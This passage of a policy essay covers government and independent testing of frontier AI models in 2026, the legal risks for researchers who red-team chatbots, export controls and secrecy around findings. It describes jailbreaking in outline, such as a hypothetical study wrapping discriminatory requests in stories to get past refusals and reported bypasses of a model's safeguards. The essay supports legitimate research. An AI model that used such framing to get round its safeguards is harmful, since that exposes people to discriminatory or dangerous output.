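Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although American bodies did get access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

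Three weeks later it happened again, with both companies. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs and which had helped to stop the other institute's reports in June.

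A senior American official defended the request to Politico, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro got no reply from either company, so the account relies on unnamed sources. As reported, the request put American testers first and did not permanently ban AISI from testing the models, but in practice a delay can have the same effect as a ban. Suppose a developer allows 30 days for outside tests before a fixed launch date, and the American testers finish on day 28. AISI would then have two days for work that might need several weeks. It could continue after the launch, but the public would already be using the model and the developer would have less reason to wait for the results.

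The reports attribute the request to American policy, not to anything AISI had published, so more tact towards the companies would not have helped. Anthropic and OpenAI may have wanted AISI to test the models, since they had let it do so before and had published its findings. An institute with voluntary access needs the goodwill of the developer and of any government the developer wants to please. AISI has no say in American politics and no contract it could enforce in court.

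The £120 million that AISI received the following month will pay for more testers and better tests, but it will not give AISI a right to examine the next American model. AISI responded publicly to the September reports by saying that it works closely with the American government and leading companies, and that no country can tackle the risks alone. It did not criticise the request, understandably, because a complaint would have put its remaining access at risk.

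### The AI Security and Innovation Act

No law establishes CAISSI, so a president or commerce secretary can rename it, shrink it or close it without asking Congress. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish it in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, a few weeks after the halt began (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

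The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre and its tasks into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the 2026 appropriation. An authorisation only sets a limit, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than AISI's budget at the time. He withdrew that amendment, and another that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, because nobody yet knew the right figures. House budget rules were also an obstacle to authorising more than $20 million.

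The main benefit would be stability. Good researchers are easier to recruit to an office that the next commerce secretary cannot abolish, and Congress would have a firmer basis for asking whether the centre was doing its job. The bill also orders a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST for another part of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have talked about moving it to the Energy, War or State Department, arguing that Commerce exists to help business grow and may be reluctant to find fault with companies' products. A move to the War Department would ease that conflict but would probably make publication harder.

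The bill would leave much to the executive. Transformer describes it as letting the centre do what it already does, with more security and slightly more money, which implies that companies would still take part voluntarily. Neither Transformer nor Roll Call mentions a duty to publish or any protection for the director against removal by the White House. If the Act had been in force in 2026, the White House could probably still have forced out Burns, stopped the reports and brought the staff under its own supervision, since none of those steps required abolishing the centre.

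A larger draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the centre $100 million and the job of licensing private auditors for frontier developers. Developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The two had not introduced that draft by July, and many Democrats disliked its limits on state AI laws. The smaller bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate then. It had evidently not become law by the autumn, when the centre took its new name from the president's order rather than the bill.

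## The legal right to test AI models without permission

Government institutes test closed models by agreement with the developers. A university researcher usually has no such agreement, but once a model is on sale, anyone can open an account and look for faults. Whether that is legal depends on the company's terms and on laws that long predate chatbots.

Suppose a researcher at an American university suspects that a popular chatbot can help landlords discriminate. The chatbot refuses when a landlord asks outright for an excuse to reject tenants with foreign names, but she thinks it would comply if the request were part of a story. She plans to send it 20,000 such prompts, count how many succeed, and publish the results.

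### Four risks for one researcher

A researcher accepts the company's terms when she opens her account, and they almost certainly forbid trying to bypass the safeguards, so she is in breach of contract from the first day of testing. The company could sue her. It would struggle to prove that prompts she had paid for did it much harm, but defending a lawsuit is expensive even if she wins.

The company is more likely to suspend her account, which is quick and doesn't require a judge. She would then lose this study and any others that rely on the same account.

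The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main American anti-hacking law, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer with valid access to a database did not break this law by taking money to search it. By that reasoning, a researcher who sends prompts the company forbids from a valid account probably commits no crime. She runs a greater legal risk if the company bans her and she opens a second account. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

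Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot helps landlords discriminate. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which helps organizations collect reports of flaws in their software, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

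The last risk comes from section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It bars people from breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Some of the software behind a chatbot is probably copyrighted, so the company might argue that its safeguards are locks and that her stories break them.

### Company rules in 2024 and 2026

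*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that these risks deter research. The 23 researchers combined the review of seven developers' policies mentioned earlier with their own red-teaming experience. They knew of people who had lost accounts while doing public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator company Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. Only three of the seven companies seemed to have an appeals process.

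They withheld most details to protect the people involved. An exception was the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23, who helped show that Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without giving a warning or a reason. It also warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

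The researchers also described less visible effects. Some people chose tamer subjects, such as testing text instead of more provocative images. Others showed their findings only to close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. These observations came from informal talks among the 23 and their colleagues, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. The observations are good evidence that the problem existed, but they cannot show how much research the field lost.

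The open letter of March 2024 also called for a safe harbour. Its more than 350 signatures show that many researchers wanted protection, but not how many had dropped a project for lack of it. The campaign had at least one early success when OpenAI, after reading a draft of the paper, extended its existing safe harbour for security research to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and his colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered.

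Company policies had changed less by 2026 than the campaigners hoped. OpenAI still invites hackers who act in good faith to report security flaws, and it pays for some reports. CyberScoop found that OpenAI also chooses outside red teamers through an application process and decides what work to commission from them, in some cases as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and not to disclose it without notice from the company. It also supports their right to publish eventually and asks only to coordinate the timing. These terms are reasonable for somebody who has found a way into Anthropic's servers, but they don't suit the landlord study, which is meant to measure how often the fault occurs and therefore needs far more than one successful prompt.

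### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for one that would let people get past access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers) and a group of academics that included Klyman wanted it to cover all "trustworthiness" research, including work on discrimination and other harmful output. The organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected. They feared that the exemption would also let people tamper with disc players, because manufacturers were putting AI into them.

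The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024. In the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, called the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was not the obstacle to it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the Register's advice (*Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

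The Register went through the researchers' methods one at a time:

- Opening a new account after a ban, or using a valid account in a way the terms forbid, does not break a lock. Most district courts that had considered valid passwords had taken this view. Hacking the login system would be different.
- Limits on how fast a user can send prompts are not locks either. A researcher who slows down to stay under the limit is closer to obeying the rules than to breaking them.
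- Filters, hidden instructions and safety training do not control access to a work, because a nearly endless variety of prompts gets through without any key. The system handles a jailbreak prompt, which is worded to get round the safeguards, in the same way as any other.

On this reading, the landlord study probably does not violate section 1201, even if the researcher needs a second account. But the Register found only that section 1201 does not cover such conduct, and added that she was not approving it. The second account could still create legal risk under the CFAA.

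The Register also found the evidence thin. In one study, researchers had cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts, but they did not say that fear of section 1201 had influenced them. Southen opened two more accounts and finished his project. Several teams had published jailbreaks of ChatGPT and other chatbots without apparent trouble. The Register even quoted Longpre and his colleagues against the petition, because they had written that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions.

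Two other parts of the government were more sympathetic. One of them, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with most of the Register's reading, but thought that a researcher who tricked a model into revealing its hidden instructions would be breaking a digital lock. It also noted that a person might accept the penalty for violating a company's terms but not the heavier liability under section 1201.

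The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI and, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, to call for specific legal protections. The department later said it was exploring protections under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws. It had the power to provide them, since it had written the 2022 policy, but in January 2026 Cohen was still describing a lack of guidance.

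The Register was probably right that writing a clever prompt does not count as breaking a digital lock. Her reasoning on deterrence was less convincing. She did not require examples of threatened lawsuits, but she counted the absence of any concrete case against the petition, even though studies that researchers were too afraid to start leave little evidence. But she had a good reason not to grant an exemption just to be safe, because it might have implied that everything outside it was illegal.

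If a company threatens to sue a researcher under section 1201 over a jailbreak, the researcher's lawyer can cite the Copyright Office's reading of the law, but a court could still disagree. An exemption would have given researchers more certainty for three years.

### The next review

The next review is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which has met opposition, so the exemption for security research looks safe. Advocates of AI research would have a stronger case than in 2024 if they could submit signed statements from people who dropped a project on legal advice.

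Politics could affect who makes the decision. The Trump administration tried to remove the Register, Shira Perlmutter, in May 2025, shortly after her office published a draft report on AI training that was unfavourable to some AI companies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay while the litigation continues, according to Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026). A post on Techdirt's *copyright office* page reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill the same month that would have the president appoint the Register, subject to Senate confirmation. If the bill became law, a president close to the AI industry could choose the official who judges whether researchers need protection from that industry.

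### Four remedies

Longpre and his colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive the conflicting parts of its terms. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. The landlord study needs both promises, because a company that agreed not to sue the researcher could still suspend the account.

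They also insisted that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves, so their existing promises gave the least protection to researchers whose findings they most disliked.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text for the legal half of this idea. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if third parties sue them. With a shared text, researchers don't have to interpret a different policy for every company. But it covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and HackerOne's announcement includes no promise to keep accounts open. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer in the announcement,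 but customers have to adopt the framework separately.

A statute could bind companies that would never volunteer. It could also limit prosecutions, which no company can promise to do, and let courts decide what counts as good faith. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress already encourages companies to reward and protect security research, but not AI safety research. But legislation is slow, and lawmakers would have to define the research they wanted to protect, which was one concern of those who opposed the copyright exemption.

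The remaining option is protected access, where someone other than the developer decides who may test a model. Longpre and his colleagues suggested that universities or the National AI Research Resource, the public computing programme described earlier, could approve researchers and give them access keys. Each institution would answer for any misuse of its keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan in a similar role for research on its social media data. Outside approval would protect researchers from company favouritism, but a government programme could also favour some researchers over others. A team that wanted to test a system the administration was promoting might prefer to get its key from a university.

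| Remedy | Lawsuit by the company | Account suspension | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy of 2022 | No protection | No protection | Protects security research from federal CFAA charges |
| HackerOne framework | Protects research on the adopter's own systems | No stated protection | Makes a CFAA charge harder, because the access is authorised |
| Technical safe harbour | No protection by itself | Protects researchers who follow the rules | No protection |
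| Statute | Could protect | Could protect if lawmakers included it | Could protect |
| Access through a university or public body | Depends on the agreement | Protects approved researchers | Makes a CFAA charge harder |

None of these safe harbours would help much with testing the welfare ministry's fraud-detection model, since the public cannot open an account on it. An outsider would have to break in or ask the ministry. Safe harbours widen the gap that the theory of tolerance predicts, because they make it easier to study companies' products but not the state's systems.

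### Europe and Britain

European Union law gives some researchers a right to company data without the company's permission. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as effects on elections or fundamental rights. A national regulator decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The publication requirement is unusual and valuable because many research contracts let someone delay publication.

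A company can ask the regulator to change a researcher's data request if it would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness. The bigger limitation is that the law covers platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. If the landlord researcher worked in Europe, she might be able to use the law to study a chatbot inside a designated search engine, but not a model that a company sells only to businesses. Even where the law applies, it would give her data about how a service behaves but would not permit her to attack it.

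The EU's AI Act exempts some research from its own rules, but it does not give researchers a right to use anyone else's model. The Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore train a deceptive model to study deception without meeting the duties that a commercial developer would face. Researchers are still bound by any terms they accepted and by national hacking laws.

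Britain's hacking law is stricter than America's in one respect. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access to a computer is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, and the Act has no defence for research in the public interest. Security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards. Its value to AI researchers would depend on how the government defined a vulnerability. If the definition covered only ways into a computer, the defence would not protect a British version of the landlord study.

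### Could attackers claim the same protection?

The main objection to broad protection is that criminals would use it too. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack sends much the same prompts as a researcher testing whether the model would give it, and could claim to be doing research if the company noticed. The Register also worried that researchers would be using other people's servers without permission, and that heavy use could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

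Longpre and his colleagues reply that protection can depend on how people behave rather than who they claim to be. Researchers would have to report a flaw promptly, leave other users' data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules, or any existing law, would lose the protection. HackerOne applies the same principle to ordinary security research, so someone who demands money to keep quiet about a flaw gets no safe harbour.

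This reply is strong for lawsuits, because a court looks at the evidence afterwards, and an attacker who never reported anything to the company would have no report to show the judge. It is weaker for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone before it knows what they will do. Suppose a company's monitoring flags 1,000 accounts a day and only 10 belong to researchers. If the company spared everyone who claimed to be a researcher, many of the other 990 account holders would soon make the same claim.

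Advance approval by a university solves most of that problem, but it excludes people who don't belong to an institution. Southen, an artist, might not have qualified. Longpre and his colleagues therefore also suggest an independent appeals process, which would be slower but open to anyone.

Disclosure rules also have a drawback. Ninety days is long enough that the company may have replaced the model before the public learns what was wrong with it. The delay is easy to justify for a prompt that helps people make weapons, which export and secrecy rules may restrict anyway, but harder to justify for the landlord study. Landlords could misuse the exact prompts, but the researcher could withhold those and publish the failure rate immediately, so that tenants and regulators would know about the problem while people were still using the model.

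## Secrecy and export rules that limit open research

The US government can classify some findings, and it can require a licence before anyone shares certain technical knowledge with a foreigner. These powers would not affect the landlord study, but they matter for research on whether AI models can help people build weapons, attack computers or break codes, which is also the research governments most want.

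### Classification and export licences

Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see classified information. President Barack Obama's 2009 order limits classification to information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce for it, and exempts basic research with no clear link to national security. A professor who tests a chatbot with private money and no government data is therefore unlikely to have the results classified.

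Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A team that tested whether a chatbot could help design a hydrogen bomb might create secret information by getting a good answer.

Export law reaches further into universities. The Commerce Department lists goods, software and technical knowledge that need a licence for export to certain countries. Sharing listed technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a method needs a licence for China, a professor in Ohio needs one to explain it to a doctoral student from China, unless the student is a permanent resident. A deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

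Most AI safety research isn't on the export control list. The nearest entry covers know-how for developing software that breaks into computers, and the rules exempt reporting flaws to people who can fix them. Few professors know the list well, so in practice professors rely on a broader exemption for research they intend to publish.

### The fundamental research exclusion

Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, after years of argument over whether the Soviet Union was learning too much from American science. The directive covers fundamental research, which Stony Brook University's *How is Fundamental Research Defined?* describes as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires an agency to control such research when funding it at a university, the agency must classify it, and should decide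 whether to do so before awarding the grant. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict the work or its publication.

The directive ends with an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes" (transcript from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS, 1985). *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary critique, called this phrase a loophole because export law is a statute. Agencies also sometimes failed to follow the rule. In 2008 the Defense Department told its offices to stop putting security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, after complaints that such restrictions had multiplied since the September 2001 attacks, according to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*.

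Universities trace their exemption from export licensing to the directive, as COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) does, but the export regulations now contain their own version, the fundamental research exclusion, which also covers privately funded work. Under it, research results need no licence if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

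| Project | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university team proves a theorem about alignment and posts it online | Inside the exclusion | The team accepted no limits |
| A team red-teams an open-weight model and publishes the results | Inside | Anyone can already download the model |
| A sponsor may remove its own trade secrets from the draft | Inside | The regulations allow this kind of review |
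| A sponsor may veto the paper | Outside while the veto lasts | The team accepted a limit on publication |
| A team tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement | Mixed | Findings may qualify if the team is free to publish them, but the developer's confidential information does not |

A team that loses the exclusion may still not need a licence, because its work may not be on the list. But someone has to check, and a cautious university may keep foreign students off the project until the check is finished.

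Delaying publication is awkward for the same reason. The regulations allow a short delay to protect a patent without losing the exclusion, and they restore the exclusion once any other restriction ends. They do not clearly cover a team that promises to keep a flaw confidential for 90 days while a company repairs it. If the flaw involves listed technology, the professor in Ohio could need a licence to discuss it with a student during the 90 days, yet be free to publish it afterwards.

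### Three earlier attempts at secrecy

In the 1970s academics began to publish strong codes, which until then had mostly been the work of militaries and intelligence agencies. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, warned an engineering society in 1977 that its conferences might violate export law, but the academics went ahead. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, sought a compromise, and in 1981 a panel that included academics recommended voluntary review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse.

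The NSA objected to few papers. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish two ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, which suggests that the system was not entirely voluntary for those who needed the government's business. But a reviewer had already given a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet. The review failed to stop strong codes from spreading, because the most important ideas were in print before it began and foreign researchers had no reason to take part. The public benefited from this failure, since online banking and shopping came to depend on those ideas.

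In the second case, the government went to court, and in March 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a small political magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The Progressive ran the article in its November issue. The injunction delayed publication by about half a year and made the article famous. No country is known to have used the article to build a hydrogen bomb, and any country that tried would first have needed an atomic bomb to set it off, so there may have been little harm to prevent.

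The H5N1 dispute was closer to modern safety research, because the scientists were studying a danger to prevent it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Both teams had US public funding. In December a US government advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the methods and the exact mutations. Flu researchers paused such experiments the next month.

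The plan to redact the papers then ran into trouble because nobody had a working system for giving the missing details to the health officials and scientists who needed them. After Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, the board changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by June 2012. The Dutch government had also made Fouchier get an export licence before he could send his manuscript to Science, an American journal. The restrictions delayed the papers by about four to six months. Nobody is known to have used them to cause harm, though that is limited comfort with a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

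These cases are famous partly because the secrecy broke down. If officials have ever persuaded an author to drop a dangerous paper, outsiders probably haven't heard of it. Still, the known cases suggest that a secret doesn't last long if other people are working on the same problem with the same tools. Hansen reproduced Morland's work, and two flu laboratories reached similar results within months of each other.

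### The June 2026 order and memorandum

The June order that gave security agencies a bigger part in testing AI also made much of that testing secret. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Donald Trump told officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

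This part of the order mentions researchers once, as people with whom officials may share assessments "as appropriate". The trusted partners are meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order does not require them to be independent, and no provision allows them to publish. A university team that specialised in finding faults could ask to be a partner, but a power company would more obviously fit those purposes.

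The White House published a national security memorandum the same week. Hindustan Times noted that the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. The omission mattered to outsiders because CAISI, as a civilian agency, had been able to share its findings. Officials had already halted CAISI's public reports, and analysts thought such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies had more control.

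### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

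A red-teaming result seems to have prompted the export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports said that an American company had told senior officials about a way round the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither its letter nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out. A group of security experts still tried to assess the dispute. Alex Stamos, who organised their open letter, told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but not far ahead of the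 others.

The department had used such private letters before, mostly to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. It was new for the department to treat a model as controlled technology and prompting it remotely as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it treat such use as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

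The fundamental research exclusion would not have helped a professor halfway through a study of Fable, because it protects what researchers discover, and the model belonged to Anthropic. Nothing in the accounts of the letter suggests that she would have been barred from analysing and publishing answers she had already saved, but she could not have collected more or let anyone repeat the experiment.

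On 26 June, Lutnick loosened the controls on Mythos, but not Fable, for certain trusted partners, which Anthropic described as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards.

So the restriction may have made the models somewhat harder to misuse, while the injunction against The Progressive achieved less. It also gave developers a new reason to fear red teamers, because officials might read a damaging report and shut down the product worldwide. Some companies will respond by making their models safer, and some will probably let fewer outsiders test them.

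### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework around the deadline set by the June order. On 4 August they presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, but did not publish it. The process itself is classified, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026). The framework united safety advocates and opponents of regulation against it, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were also unhappy.

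The framework covers only closed models with leading capabilities and implications for national security. Trump's advisers told the companies that open-weight models would fall outside it, according to *What Frontier Agents Do When the Guardrails Come Off*. This is a strange gap in a safety programme, since nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. But the gap helps outside researchers, who can go on testing those models without dealing with the framework.

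For closed models, outsiders can't tell which ones the government has examined, what the tests were or what counts as a pass. The public order states that its section on testing does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios story that interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong. If that is accurate, a voluntary scheme has blocked products on evidence that no independent scientist has seen. Outsiders can't check whether the NSA was right to block those models, or whether it let through others that it should have stopped.

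### The withheld cryptographic findings

In 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics to find new weaknesses in codes, and Anthropic handled its discoveries in three different ways.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on HAWK, an experimental method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The next day, HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition to become an American standard, the kind of response that open research is supposed to make possible.

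In November, Anthropic showed draft papers to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them on the 30th. The main result was a faster attack on some of the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. The attack would need a quantum computer, and it beats older attacks only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today, but this time they withheld the details. Their joint statement, on OpenAI's website, names no affected algorithm. The companies wrote that they are "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines", have restricted access to the findings, and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They added that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new standards designed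 to resist quantum computers.

The government had also tried to limit the research itself. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked both companies to suspend it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* cites a Financial Times report of a narrower request, under which small teams could continue if they coordinated with the agency. It is unclear how far the companies complied. The theory of tolerance set out earlier predicts that governments will restrict publication more readily than research, but here officials wanted to restrict both. A likely reason is fear of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the work, and withholding a method from publication does not protect it if someone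 can break into the company that holds it.

The December statement frustrated academic cryptographers because they could not check the findings, look for a repair or work out which other codes share the flaw. NSA guidance from three days earlier was little help. In it, the agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several common encryption methods but, as Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds*, did not state that any of them was broken. Outsiders got one independent opinion, from Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

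### When secrecy helps and what it costs

The best argument for restriction is that some findings can be used directly to cause harm. A criminal could use a paper on breaking a current encryption method the day it appeared, while defenders would need years to replace the method. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of engineers and advance knowledge, expect to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. Federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and 2035 for the rest. The usual 90 days of confidentiality would be too short to help. Spies are also collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and replacing the encryption can't protect messages they have already copied.

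This argument is strong for the December findings, and would be equally strong for a prompt that reliably got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, if the developer could not block it quickly. Its weak point is that others may make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, much as the two flu laboratories did, so a third may soon do the same. Secrecy may still be worthwhile if it gives banks and governments a year to replace their codes and they use it, but they will hurry less if they don't know how bad the problem is.

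The best argument against restriction is that outside researchers cannot check an unpublished evaluation. Suppose a secret test of hacking ability has 50 tasks, and the government treats any model that solves at least 60% of them as dangerous. Twelve of the tasks are impossible to solve because of errors the testers haven't noticed. A model that solves 29 of the 38 working tasks, or 76%, officially scores 58% and is classed as safe. Outside researchers would have a good chance of finding the errors if they could see the tasks, but only people the agency clears can review a classified test.

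Rules that let officials withhold dangerous findings can also be used to hide embarrassing ones. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise for NIST and found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Officials did not need to classify the report or invoke an export rule to withhold it. If they had done either, the people who talked to WIRED about it would have risked prison.

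The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of information. Attackers want the method, while the public mainly needs to know how serious the problem is, which systems it affects and whether anyone competent has checked. The hard cases are those where telling the public these things would also reveal the method. Naming the weak algorithm in December would have shown hostile codebreakers where to look, so the companies had a reasonable case for keeping quiet. But an attacker would learn very little from the number of tasks in a government benchmark and the average score of each model.

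### Delay, redaction and vetted access

Anthropic tried delayed release with its November papers, with only moderate success. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), twenty-one cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose a broken code, and they serve independently of their employers. The group read Anthropic's drafts and published its own assessment on the same day as the papers. It judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards and advised everyone to keep moving to them.

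Rumours had spread in the weeks before. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had heard about the main paper, posted a cryptographic hash of its title, a code computed from the text that should have let him prove later that he knew about the paper without revealing anything. But a title is short enough to guess, and someone had guessed it by the next morning, according to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, told the public that Bitcoin was not affected, and later asked why Anthropic had left that job to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic could easily have prevented much of the panic with a short early notice that the results threatened no system in use.

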